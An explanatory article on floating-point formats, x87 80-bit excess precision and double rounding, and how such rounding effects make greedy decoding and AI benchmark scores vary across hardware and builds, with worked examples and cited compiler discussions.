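# Wider internal floating-point precision and the reproducibility of AI benchmark scores: the x87 80-bit case and what it implies for reporting

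## Floating-point numbers, rounding, and how a benchmark score is computed

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI models, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Developers use these scores to compare models. The same model can score differently on the same questions when different people run the test, although readers tend to treat a published score as a property of the model. This can happen because a model computes its answers through billions of additions and multiplications on numbers of limited length, and the last digits of those numbers can depend on the processor, software and settings.

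Programmers met this problem long before language models existed. The classic case is the x87, the older floating-point unit of Intel-compatible processors. Its registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, are 80 bits wide even when a program specifies 64 or 32, so the same source code could return different numbers on different machines. The order in which a processor carries out its operations can also change a result. Software defaults unrelated to arithmetic, such as the fixed wording that a program wraps around each question, can change a benchmark score too.

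### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number is a number in scientific notation, with base 2 instead of base 10. It has a sign, a significand that holds the digits, and an exponent that sets how far to shift the point. For example, 20 is +1.25 × 2^4, or +1.0100000 × 2^4 with the significand in binary.

A floating-point format fixes how many bits go to each part. The number of binary digits in the significand is the format's precision, p. Except for zero and the smallest numbers, a binary significand begins with 1, so most formats don't store that digit. BF16, the 16-bit "bfloat" format that Google proposed for neural networks, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven stored significand bits, so its precision is 8, counting the unstored leading 1. The x87 format does store the leading digit.

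The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives the precisions and largest values below. The last column follows from the precision.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand precision (bits) | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 3.39 × 10^38 | 0.0078 |
| FP16 ("half") | 16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
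| FP32 ("single") | 32 | 8 | 24 | 3.40 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| FP64 ("double") | 64 | 11 | 53 | 1.80 × 10^308 | 2.2 × 10^−16 |
| x87 80-bit | 80 | 15 | 64 | 1.19 × 10^4932 | 1.1 × 10^−19 |

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. FP16 has three more bits of precision, but its largest finite value is 65,504. BF16 has the full exponent of FP32, so software can convert an FP32 number by keeping the exponent and shortening the significand from 24 bits to 8, as *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) explains. The resulting format is coarse, with only about 65,000 numbers in total. According to Boldo and colleagues, Google's experiments indicated that neural network training is more sensitive to exponent range than to precision, which favors BF16.

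### Rounding and spacing

Most real numbers fall between two floating-point numbers. Even 0.1 does, because its binary digits repeat forever, as the decimal digits of 1/3 do. Arithmetic often produces such numbers too. For example, the exact product of two 8-digit significands can have 16 digits, so the processor has to round the result.

IEEE 754, the technical standard for floating-point arithmetic since 1985, requires the processor to return, for each basic operation, what it would get by computing the exact result and then rounding once to the format. The default rule is "round to nearest, ties to even". The processor returns the closer of the two neighbouring numbers, or, if the exact result is halfway between them, the one whose last significand digit is even (in binary, a 0). This tie rule has no bias upwards or downwards, which matters in long sums.

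Goldberg explained in his 1991 tutorial, *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic*, that the basic operations give results identical in every bit on any two machines that follow the standard. That guarantee covers only single operations in a given format, so results can still differ if the operations run in a different order or if a processor computes in a wider format than the program specifies.

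The maximum rounding error depends on the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers. At precision p, the numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−p+1) apart, so rounding to nearest changes a result by at most half that distance.

Between 16 and 32, e = 4, so the spacing in BF16 is 2^(4−8+1) = 2^−3 = 0.125, and 20, 20.125 and 20.25 are consecutive BF16 numbers. An exact result of 20.07 becomes 20.125. An exact result of 20.0625 lies halfway between 20 and 20.125, which are 160 and 161 steps of 0.125. Since 160 is even, the processor returns 20. In FP32 the spacing over the same range is 2^(4−24+1) = 2^−19, or about 0.0000019. From 16 up to 32, BF16 has 128 numbers and FP32 has more than eight million.

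The spacing between consecutive floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. In BF16, the number just before 65,536 (2^16) is 65,280, a gap of 256, and the number just after it is 66,048, a gap of 512.

### The order of addition

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Rounding after each step breaks this rule. Suppose a machine works in decimal and keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and a second 0.4 disappears in the same way:

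(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

Now add the small numbers first. Their sum is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101:

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The exact total is 100.8, so the second order happens to come closer, but the machine rounded correctly at every step in both orders.

The same thing happens in the formats that AI models use. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. The gap between representable numbers just above 1 is 0.0078, so adding anything below about 0.0039 to 1 leaves it unchanged. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078, but adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1.0. In FP32 both orders give identical bits for this sum. Extra precision makes such differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. When the paper sums 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last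 bit even in FP32.

Longer sums can give more distinct results when the order of addition changes. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, a short program shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them after each shuffle. The exact total is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals, all within about 10^−16 of zero.

Floating-point arithmetic gives the same bits every time if the numbers, their format, the rounding rule and the order of operations stay the same. The result can differ if any of these changes, and AI systems do change the order, mostly for speed.

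Changing the width can also change the result, even if the order of the additions stays the same. If the decimal machine held its running total in four digits, the first sum would go from 100 to 100.4 to 100.8, and rounding to three digits at the end would give 101 instead of 100. The x87's 80-bit registers have this effect in binary.

### How a language model chooses its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model is a large collection of fixed numbers called weights. To find the next token, the computer runs the text so far through a stack of layers that consist largely of matrix products, each of which is made up of many sums of products.

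The last step is one more matrix product, z = Eh (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*). Here h is the list of numbers that the final layer outputs, E is a table with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, and z has one entry, called a logit, for each token. A logit is the token's raw score as a candidate for the next place in the text. TinyLlama-1.1B, the small model that Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) use for most of their experiments in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, has 22 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 2,048 numbers. Each of its logits is therefore a sum of 2,048 products, and this step takes about 65 million multiplications for each token of text.

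A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(V))),

where V is the size of the vocabulary.

The software commonly picks the next token in one of two ways. In greedy decoding, it takes the token with the highest logit. In sampling, it divides the logits by a number called the temperature and draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it out, while a setting of zero normally means greedy decoding. In an example from a University of Washington lecture, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", whereas unrestricted sampling produces "accordion Tuesday gravel". The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for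 the next one.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding removes only the randomness of sampling. Two runs may still compute different logits, so greedy decoding may not be reproducible, though many people expect it to be.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so in exact arithmetic, adding 1,000 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. In floating-point arithmetic, their absolute size matters too. BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, so the differences between larger logits are less precise. For logits between 16 and 32, the smallest nonzero difference BF16 can represent is 0.125, which splits the probability between two tokens about 53 to 47. Logits whose exact values are 20.01 and 20.05 both round to 20, and the software needs a convention to break the tie, such as taking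 the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

Such ties occur in practice. Du and colleagues gave TinyLlama the same 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, using greedy decoding for both. The two outputs differed on 59 problems, and on 30 of those the two leading BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step where the outputs diverged. Ties are more likely when logits are much larger. *FoAViS* (2026), a paper on a system that learns where to look in an image, notes that BF16 numbers near 40,000 are 256 apart, and reports a tie for first place in roughly 10 to 25% of the probability maps it checked.

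The spacing given by the formula also shows up in the output of a running model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on the same texts alone and in groups of 32, and recorded how the gap between the top two logits changed. The smallest nonzero change was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078125 in FP16 and about 0.000001 in FP32. These are the spacings that the formula gives for numbers between 8 and 16: 2^−4, 2^−7 and 2^−20.

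### From text to score

The model's text still has to become a mark. For a problem with a numerical answer, a marking program typically extracts the final number from the text and compares it with the key. For a programming task it runs the code that the model wrote against a set of tests. Each question then counts as 1 or 0, and the score in points out of 100 is

score = 100 × (questions answered correctly) / N,

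where N is the number of questions.

One question is therefore worth 100/N points. On a 30-question test, such as the 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, each question is worth 3.33 points and only 31 scores are possible. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, each is worth 0.51 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines a 20-question test of tool use, with questions worth 5 points each.

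Yuan and colleagues describe two common ways of running such a test. Some researchers use greedy decoding and report a single run. Others sample, repeat the test several times and report the average, which makes the steps between possible scores smaller. A 30-question test repeated 64 times produces 1,920 marked answers, each worth about 0.05 points.

Researchers can also put error bars on a score, using the statistics set out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For N independent questions and a share s of correct answers, the textbook standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/N. For a model that gets half the questions right, this is about 9.1 points when N is 30 and 3.6 points when N is 198. With fewer than a few hundred questions, the usual step from a standard error to a confidence interval becomes unreliable, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues. This kind of error bar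 describes how far the score might have moved with a different selection of similar questions, not how far it might move if the same questions were run on another processor. In that case, the score of a greedy run changes only if at least one answer switches between right and wrong, and each switch moves the score by 3.33 points on the 30-question test or 0.51 points on the 198-question test.

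## How the x87's 80-bit registers make the same code return different results

The x87 is named after the 8087, a separate chip that Intel released in 1980 to do floating-point arithmetic for its 8086 processor. Later Intel-compatible processors include the unit on the main chip. Because its registers are 80 bits wide, a result can depend on how long each number stays in a register before going to memory. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* (Monniaux, 2008) documents many such cases, often with the exact compiler version that produced them.

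### From memory to register and back

An x87 calculation on 32-bit or 64-bit numbers goes through these steps:

1. The processor loads a number from memory into one of eight registers and converts it to the 80-bit format. The conversion is exact, since every 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point number is also an 80-bit one.
2. It carries out the operation and rounds the result to 64 significand bits.
3. Later operations can take the result straight from the register, with all 64 bits.
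4. When the program stores the result in memory as a 32-bit or 64-bit number, the processor rounds it again, to 24 or 53 bits.

Oracle's *x86 Behavior and Implementation* notes that the conversions happen at every load and store. Dawson (2012), in *In-depth*, compared the machine code for two one-line C functions, one multiplying 64-bit numbers and the other 32-bit numbers. The code differed only in the size of the numbers it read and wrote, and both multiplications ran at register precision. The type a programmer declares therefore fixes the format in memory, while the processor may compute in a wider one. Programmers call the extra digits excess precision.

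The mismatch is between the x87's 80-bit floating-point registers and the 32-bit and 64-bit formats used in memory. It doesn't involve the 32-bit general registers of a 32-bit processor, which hold integers and memory addresses. A program can copy the bits of a 32-bit floating-point number into a general register, but the processor has already rounded the number to 32 bits by then.

SSE, the floating-point unit that Intel added with the Pentium III and extended to 64-bit numbers with the Pentium 4, avoids this mismatch by rounding each result directly to 32 or 64 bits. Compilers generally use SSE for 64-bit programs, and for many years they used the x87 for 32-bit ones. As Monniaux points out, the same program can therefore give different results on the same machine, depending on whether it is compiled in 32-bit or 64-bit mode.

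Lin, a computer scientist at National Taiwan University, shows this in lecture slides with a program that squares two 32-bit numbers:

| Number in the source code | Square, 64-bit build | Square, 32-bit x87 build |
|---|---|---|
| 123.123 | 15159.2734375000 | 15159.2733995339 |
| 123.125 | 15159.7656250000 | 15159.7656250000 |

Both builds start from the same inputs. FP32 can't represent 123.123 exactly, and the nearest value it can represent is about 123.1230011. The exact square of that value has 46 significant bits. The 64-bit build rounds the square to FP32's 24 significant bits, which gives 15159.2734375. FP32 numbers of this size are 2^−10, or about 0.00098, apart.

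In the 32-bit build, the x87 register holds all 46 bits of the square. C's printing function takes its argument as a 64-bit number, whose 53 bits of precision are also enough, so nothing is rounded and the program prints the exact square to ten decimal places.

The number 123.125 is 985/8. Its square, 970,225/64, has only 20 significant bits and fits in every format involved, so the two builds agree.

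The x87 figure is closer to the exact square of the number in memory. Neither figure is very close to the square of 123.123, which is 15159.273129, because converting 123.123 to FP32 introduces an error about seven times the difference between the builds. Lin also got the x87 figure from a 64-bit build by telling the compiler to use the x87, so the difference comes from the floating-point unit and not from the rest of the machine.

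### Which values reach memory

The x87 has only eight registers. When a calculation needs more, the compiler spills some intermediate results, moving them to memory and reloading them later. GCC, a widely used compiler, spills a value at the width of its declared type, according to its wiki. A value declared as 64-bit therefore loses 11 bits of its significand when it is spilled, even though the source code shows no store. According to the wiki, two routines can add the same numbers in the same order and get different totals because only one of them spills.

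The decimal machine from the previous section, with a four-digit running total and a three-digit final result, got 101 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If the compiler spills the total to three-digit memory after the first addition, 100.4 becomes 100. The second addition gives 100.4 again, and the final store rounds it to 100 instead of 101.

A much larger difference appears when an intermediate result is too big for the declared type. Monniaux computed `v*v/v` for v = 10^308, which should give back v. The square is 10^616, and the largest 64-bit number is about 1.8 × 10^308, so in 64-bit arithmetic the square becomes infinity, and so does the result. An x87 register can hold numbers up to about 10^4932, so the square doesn't overflow and the division gives 10^308.

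Monniaux then varied the program and its compilation, using version 4.0.1 of gcc (GCC's C compiler):

- With the square in a named variable, an optimised build printed 10^308 because the variable stayed in a register. A build without optimisation saved the variable to memory and reloaded it, and printed infinity.
- With the squaring and the division in separate functions, an unoptimised build also printed infinity. The first function returned its result in an x87 register, at full width, but gcc passed it to the second function through memory as a 64-bit number. In an optimised build, gcc copied the second function's code into the place of the call. No argument went through memory, and the program printed 10^308.
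- Adding a statement that prints the square made the final result infinity in every build, because the call to the printing function forced the square into memory.

Higher optimisation levels don't always give more precision. Monniaux compiled a Java version of the program with gcj, which translates Java to machine code. On the x87, the program printed infinity without optimisation and 10^308 at the first optimisation level. At the third level it printed infinity again, because gcj had computed the answer during compilation in strict 64-bit arithmetic.

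Programmers add print statements and switch off optimisation when looking for a bug, but either step can remove or introduce the behaviour they are trying to find.

One of Monniaux's cases comes from code for a real safety-critical system. To bring an angle into the range from −180 to 180 degrees, a function adds 180, divides by 360, takes the whole part and subtracts that many full turns from the angle. Monniaux gave it the largest 64-bit number below 180. In an optimised x87 build, the sum stayed in a register as slightly less than 360. The quotient was slightly less than 1, its whole part was 0, and the function correctly returned the angle unchanged. In an unoptimised build, writing the sum to memory rounded it to exactly 360. The whole part was then 1, and the function returned a number just below −180, outside its range. A program that uses the result to look up a value in a table could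 then read whatever lies in memory before the table.

The wider registers hid a flaw here that appears in 64-bit arithmetic. Ordinary tests on an optimised PC build would not have found it. Monniaux discovered it only because ASTRÉE, a tool that proves properties of programs, could not prove that the output stays in range.

Lin gives an example from machine learning. LIBSVM is a program that trains support vector machines, a type of classifier, by improving a solution step by step until it meets a stopping rule. Lin trained the same classifier on the same data with several builds:

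| Floating-point unit | Optimisation | Steps to finish | Constant term of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | None (level 0) | 2,872 | 1.145512 |
| SSE | `-Ofast`, which permits reordering | 2,910 | 1.145510 |
| x87 | None (level 0) | 2,941 | 1.145513 |
| x87 | Level 1 | 2,826 | 1.145510 |

On SSE, the ordinary optimization levels from 0 to 3 all gave the same result. The `-Ofast` option changed it because it lets the compiler reorder operations. On the x87, even the first level of optimization changed the result, which Lin attributes to values moving between registers and memory. The four trained classifiers were nearly identical, each with 107 support vectors (the training examples that define the classifier) and the same training objective value to six decimal places. The rounding mostly affected how many steps the program took to train them.

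Small differences can still decide whether a program passes a test. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, marks a submission by running it on test cases, much as a coding benchmark does. In *Explanation to weird/strange floating point behaviors in C++*, pajenegod (2020) lists complaints from Codeforces users, including one whose program failed in the 64-bit build and passed in the 32-bit build. pajenegod attributes such cases to excess precision, since the 32-bit compiler did all floating-point arithmetic in the 80-bit format by default.

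The problem persists on 32-bit systems. Campbell (2024) reported in *NetBSD Problem Report #58434* that a logarithm function for 32-bit numbers sometimes returned a 32-bit result and sometimes a 64-bit one for the same argument. This is possible because, under the calling convention on these systems, functions return floating-point results in an x87 register.

### A number that differs from its stored copy

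On the x87, a program can store a result, compute it again, and find that the two are unequal. Priest's *Differences Among IEEE 754 Implementations* gives a short program that sets a 64-bit variable q to 3.0/7.0 and then tests whether q equals 3.0/7.0. The stored q has 53 significand bits, but the second quotient may still be in a register with 64, in which case the test fails. With one compiler, the program printed "Equal" when compiled with optimisation and "Not Equal" when compiled for debugging.

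Exploring Binary's *When Doubles Don’t Behave Like Doubles* works through the bits of a similar case. The program multiplies 0.3333333333333333 by 3, with the x87 rounding to 64 significand bits. The 64-bit number closest to that decimal is (1 − 2^−54)/3, so the exact product is 1 − 2^−54, which in binary is a point followed by 54 ones. The register holds all 54, but a 64-bit number has room for only 53, so the stored copy rounds up to 1. The program then compares the stored 1 with the register's value, which is slightly below 1.

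A check for zero can fail in the same way. Monniaux divided 2^−1022 by 2^100, which gives 2^−1122. An x87 register can hold this quotient, but it becomes 0 when stored in memory as a 64-bit number, because the smallest positive 64-bit number is 2^−1074. The program checks that the quotient isn't zero, calls a function that does nothing, and checks again. When Monniaux compiled the two functions as separate files with optimisation, the quotient passed the first check and failed the second, because the call made the program reload it from memory. Without the call, it passed both.

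Extra digits can also make a result much less accurate if a program uses them for only part of a formula. Priest's example is a well-known method for computing ln(1 + x) when x is small. The method computes 1 + x several times and relies on getting the same rounded number each time, so that the errors cancel. Priest ran it on 32-bit numbers with a Fortran compiler that kept some copies of 1 + x in registers and rounded others to 32 bits. For x = 10^−10 the program returned 0, although the right answer is about 10^−10. For x = 5.97 × 10^−8 it returned 1.19 × 10^−7, about twice the right answer. Either precision would have worked if the compiler had used it throughout.

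Priest argues that neither the processor nor the compiler breaks the IEEE 754 standard in these cases. The standard requires each result to be correctly rounded to the format of its destination, and it lets the system choose the destination of an intermediate result. An 80-bit register, which has a 64-bit significand, is a legitimate destination even if the programmer declared a 64-bit number, which has a 53-bit significand.

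### Rounding twice

The x87 rounds a result once in the register and again when the program stores it. This usually gives the same result as rounding once, but not always. Saiki, Zorn and colleagues (2026), in *When Double Rounding is Correct*, give an example with two formats made for machine learning. The four-bit format E2M1 has no values between 1 and 1.5, so 1.26 rounds directly to 1.5. Rounding 1.26 to the eight-bit format E4M3 first gives 1.25, which is exactly halfway between 1 and 1.5, and the ties-to-even rule then rounds it to 1.

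The same thing happens on the x87 when a program adds 2^−53 + 2^−64 to 1. The two 64-bit numbers nearest the sum are 1 and 1 + 2^−52, and their midpoint is 1 + 2^−53.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1 + 2^−53 + 2^−64 |
| Rounded once, to 53 bits | 1 + 2^−52 |
| Rounded to 64 bits in the register | 1 + 2^−53 |
| Then rounded to 53 bits in memory | 1 |

The exact sum, 1 + 2^−53 + 2^−64, lies slightly above the midpoint between the doubles 1 and 1 + 2^−52, so rounding it once to double precision gives 1 + 2^−52. In the 80-bit register, consecutive numbers just above 1 are 2^−63 apart. The final 2^−64 is half that spacing, so the round-to-even rule for ties drops it, leaving exactly the midpoint. When the program stores the value as a double, the same rule rounds it to 1. The error is 2^−53 + 2^−64, slightly more than the 2^−53 maximum for a single rounding.

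Double rounding can also push a result up. Monniaux added 2^−53 − 2^−64 to 1 + 2^−52. A single rounding gives 1 + 2^−52, but the x87 gave 1 + 2^−51. Double rounding also affects division. The exact value of 1/(1 − 2^−53) is about 2^−106 above the midpoint 1 + 2^−53, far too little for the register to record, so the x87 gives 1, while SSE gives 1 + 2^−52. A user had noticed this difference and reported it as a bug without identifying the cause.

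Double rounding rarely changes the result of any one operation. There are 2,047 other 80-bit numbers between two neighbouring 64-bit numbers. Double rounding gives the wrong result only if the exact result is within half an 80-bit step of the midpoint, on the side away from the even neighbour. If exact results were spread evenly across the gap, this would happen about once in 4,096 operations, so it is likely to happen in a program that performs millions of them.

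A user of the programming language Objective Caml found that the same program gave slightly different results depending on which of the language's two compilers was used, and blamed Objective Caml. One compiler produced machine code that used the x87. The other produced code for an interpreter written in C, which Apple's compiler built to use SSE on Intel-based Macs. According to Monniaux, the results differed because the x87 had rounded a value twice. The difference did not appear on Linux with the same kind of processor.

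Some algorithms fail without correct rounding. A common way to make long sums more accurate is to recover the rounding error of each addition and add it back later. For s + y, where s is the larger number, the program computes t = s + y and then e = (s − t) + y. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, e is exactly the error in t. Priest shows that this fails on the x87 for s = 2^52 + 1 and y = 1/2 − 2^−54. The 80-bit register rounds the sum to 2^52 + 3/2, and storing it as a 64-bit number rounds it again to 2^52 + 2. The error is 1/2 + 2^−54, which needs 54 significant bits, one more than a 64-bit floating-point number has.

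### The precision setting

Software can set the precision to which the x87 rounds results. Two bits of the control word, a 16-bit register of settings, select 64, 53 or 24 significand bits. *Programming with the x87 FPU*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, gives 64 as the default and recommends it for most applications. The 53-bit setting removes most double rounding for 64-bit numbers. For example, the processor then rounds 1 + 2^−53 + 2^−64 directly to 1 + 2^−52, and storing the result as a 64-bit number doesn't change it.

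The x87's precision-control setting affects only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. Registers keep their 15-bit exponent at every setting, while a 64-bit number has an 11-bit exponent. With `v` = 10^308, `v*v/v` still returns 10^308 at the 53-bit setting if the square stays in a register. A reader of Exploring Binary pointed out that multiplying the largest 64-bit number by 3 and comparing the product with its stored copy also gives "Not equal" at this setting. The Motorola 68000 series also had extended registers but avoided this problem because, as Priest notes, its precision modes limited both the significand and the exponent.

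Double rounding returns with very small numbers. Below 2^−1022, a 64-bit number's exponent can't go any lower, so the number has fewer significant bits the closer it is to zero. An x87 register has a wider exponent range, so it can still keep all 53 bits. The processor therefore rounds a tiny result to 53 bits in the register and then to fewer bits when it stores the result in memory.

Monniaux gives a division whose exact result is slightly less than 1.5 times the smallest positive 64-bit number. Rounding once gives that smallest number. The x87, set to 53-bit precision, first rounds the quotient to exactly 1.5 times the smallest number, then rounds it again when storing it, and the tie rule takes it to 2 times the smallest number.

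On x87 builds, this kind of double rounding put PHP into an infinite loop when it converted the text 2.2250738585072011e-308 to a number. Exploring Binary's *Why “Volatile” Fixes the 2.2250738585072011e-308 Bug* traces the loop to a result that the x87 rounded twice near the bottom of the 64-bit range. PHP's developers fixed the bug by adding the keyword `volatile` to one line, which made the program store the relevant variables in memory.

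The setting can also make arithmetic less precise than the program's declared type. An example in Microsoft's *_control87, _controlfp, __control87_2* multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 as 64-bit numbers. It prints 1.000000000000000e-02 at the default setting and 9.999999776482582e-03 at 24 bits. A library can change the setting without the programmer's knowledge. Direct3D 9, a Microsoft graphics library, lowered it to 24 bits by default, as Dawson explains. Each thread (one of the streams of instructions that a program can run at once) has its own setting, so the same function could return different results in different threads of one program.

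Operating systems and compilers start programs with different settings:

| System | Significand bits at program start |
|---|---|
| Linux | 64 |
| FreeBSD, 32-bit | 53 |
| NetBSD, 32-bit, up to version 6 | 53 |
| DragonFly BSD, 32-bit | 53 |
| DragonFly BSD, 64-bit, since July 2012 | 64 |
| Windows, 32-bit, Visual C++ | 53 |
| Windows, 64-bit | 53 |

The main reason for the disagreement is `long double`, the C type that corresponds to the 80-bit format on most of these systems. With the significand set to 53 bits, a `long double` calculation loses 11 of its 64 significand bits. With it set to 64 bits, calculations in `double`, the 64-bit type, get excess precision and double rounding. Schultz (2008), in the FreeBSD mailing list message *cvs commit*, described the choice as one between unexpected behaviour for `double` and unexpected behaviour for `long double`. In another message in the thread,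 a developer recalled that Linux began in 1991 with 64 bits, switched to 53, and returned to 64 when gcc began to support `long double`.

In the same FreeBSD discussion, Evans (2008), in *cvs commit*, warned that making 64-bit precision work fully would take much more than changing the control word. The FreeBSD manual says that changing the precision is unsupported, because many library functions and compiler optimisations depend on the default precision.

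DragonFly BSD changed its 64-bit version from 53 significand bits to 64. Marino explained in *x86_64 FPU* (2012) that gcc and the system's binary conventions expected 64 bits, and that `long double` tests had been failing at 53. For NetBSD, Joerg proposed the wider setting in *Changing x87 precision to full 63bit as default* (2013), with a check on each program's version so that old programs would still run at 53 bits.

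On 64-bit Windows, the x87 starts at 53-bit precision, according to Microsoft's *FpCsr*, and Microsoft's library no longer lets programs change it. Most 64-bit programs do their ordinary arithmetic on SSE, which the x87 precision settings don't affect.

Some software still sets the x87's precision itself. On processors without the necessary SSE instructions, the Rust programming language's library does this when it converts decimal text to a floating-point number. Its *fpu.rs* sets the x87 to the precision of the target type before the conversion, to avoid double rounding, and restores the old setting afterwards.

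### When two roundings are harmless

Saiki and colleagues worked out when rounding twice always gives the same result as rounding once. They considered four ways of rounding: to the nearest number, towards zero, away from zero, and to odd. In rounding to odd, a result that doesn't fit exactly goes to whichever neighbour has an odd last digit. Sixteen pairs of a first and a second rounding are possible. Six are safe if the intermediate format is large enough:

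- Rounding towards zero twice, away from zero twice, or to odd twice is safe if the intermediate format contains every number in the final one. (For rounding to odd twice, it must also have at least two bits of precision.)
- Rounding to odd first, and then towards or away from zero, requires one extra bit in the intermediate format.
- Rounding to odd first, and then to nearest, requires two extra bits.

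The other ten can fail, including rounding to nearest twice, which the x87 does by default. Making the intermediate format wider doesn't help in general, because some number always lies so close to the midpoint that the first rounding moves it there. A wider format only brings these problem numbers closer to the midpoint.

Rounding to odd avoids this because it makes the last digit odd whenever the first rounding discards something. In the example with 1.26, rounding to odd in E4M3 gives 1.375 instead of 1.25. Because 1.375 is above the midpoint, the second rounding correctly gives 1.5.

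These conditions cover every possible number, but a single arithmetic operation can produce only some of those numbers. The product of two 24-bit significands has at most 48 bits, so the first rounding, to the register's 64 bits, leaves it unchanged. The quotient of two 24-bit numbers can have endless digits, but it can't be close enough to a midpoint for the register to round it to that midpoint.

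Priest gives the general rule. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots on p-bit numbers, rounding to nearest first to q bits and then to p bits is harmless if q ≥ 2p + 2. Saiki and colleagues cite the same condition from earlier work. For results that neither overflow nor fall into the range of very small numbers, it gives:

| Format of the inputs and the result | p | Bits needed (2p + 2) | FP32 as intermediate (24) | FP64 as intermediate (53) | x87 as intermediate (64) |
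|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 18 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| FP16 | 11 | 24 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| FP32 | 24 | 50 | – | harmless | harmless |
| FP64 | 53 | 108 | – | – | can fail |

On the x87, double rounding is therefore a problem for 64-bit numbers but not for 32-bit ones. Lin's square of 123.123 came out differently because the 32-bit build never rounded the product to FP32, not because of double rounding.

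The rule also covers only a single operation whose result is stored immediately. Suppose a program adds 2^−24 to 1 twice in FP32. If it stores the total after each addition, each sum is a tie that rounds back to 1. If the total stays in an x87 register until the end, the result is 1 + 2^−23, which FP32 can represent exactly.

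## Accuracy against consistency: the dispute over wider registers and how it was settled

A running total held in an x87 register usually ends up closer to the exact sum, but recompiling the program can change the result. Numerical analysts, compiler developers and working programmers disagreed for about twenty years over whether accuracy or consistency mattered more. Newer processors largely ended the dispute for ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic by making it possible to get consistent results with little loss of speed.

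### The case for wide registers

In 1976 Intel hired William Kahan, a specialist in computer arithmetic, to help design the 8087. Kahan told Severance in a 1998 interview that Intel expected to sell the chip in very large numbers, so the designers looked for the arithmetic that would suit a large market. Kahan also helped write the IEEE 754 standard. He wanted it to make ordinary code more likely to get correct results, and to let experts write portable software and prove that it worked.

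Darcy (1998), in *Re: floating point*, a message to a newsgroup about compilers, describes Kahan's view that compilers should evaluate expressions in the widest format the hardware supports, because the extra digits protect people who use an unstable formula without knowing it. Kahan thought wide registers would most help the majority of programmers, who never analyse the formulas they use.

Darcy points to Kahan's work on Heron's formula, which gives the area of a triangle with sides a, b and c as √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)), where s is half the sum of the sides. The formula goes wrong for very thin triangles, because s is then almost equal to the longest side. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits and the sides are 9, 4.53 and 4.53. It rounds 9 + 4.53 to 13.5, and 13.5 + 4.53 to 18.0. So s is 9, s − a is 0, and the computed area is zero. With four digits for intermediate results, the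 sum is 18.06, s − a is 0.03, and the area rounds to 2.34, which is correct to three digits. The formula is still unstable, but it now fails only for thinner triangles.

Wider registers also make long sums more accurate. In a 2003 message to GCC's mailing list, *Re: Floating point trouble with x86's extended precision*, Reichelt gives the example of a loop that adds up 10,000 64-bit numbers. If the total stays in a register, the processor rounds it to 64-bit format once instead of 10,000 times. It still rounds every partial total, but to 64 significand bits instead of 53, so the maximum error at each step is 2,048 times smaller. If all the numbers are positive, the worst-case relative error falls from about 1.1 × 10^−12 to about 6.5 × 10^−16.

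The registers' wider exponent range also helps. Priest, who mostly criticized how compilers used the registers, gives the example of computing a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. If the components are near 10^200, their squares are near 10^400 and overflow the 64-bit format, even though the length itself fits easily. An x87 register can hold the squares, so a simple loop works. Without the wider range, the program has to check for overflow and, if it occurs, repeat the calculation on scaled-down numbers.

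### The case for matching results

*Consistency* (2008), an essay by a working programmer, argues that few people need the protection of wider registers. It roughly estimates that 99.99% of everyday code involving some geometry or physics works well in 64-bit arithmetic, and 99% in 32-bit, without numerical analysis. These programmers need the same answer from every build and, ideally, on every machine. If the debugging and released builds disagree, a programmer may not be able to reproduce a fault that a user reports. Programmers also check a rewritten function by confirming that its output hasn't changed, and that check is useless if adding a local variable can change the last digits. The essay argues that any of the x87's answers would be acceptable if it were always the same one.

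Jim Wilson, a GCC developer, made a similar complaint in the exchange with Reichelt. He objected to rounding at places nobody could predict, not to extended precision itself, which some algorithms need. Part of the problem was in GCC, whose description of the x87 listed 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic instructions that the unit doesn't have. The optimiser therefore treated 80-bit values as 64-bit ones and rounded them whenever it ran out of registers. Wilson said that developers had known about this for over a decade and would probably never fix it, because the fix would add rounding instructions that noticeably slowed programs down.

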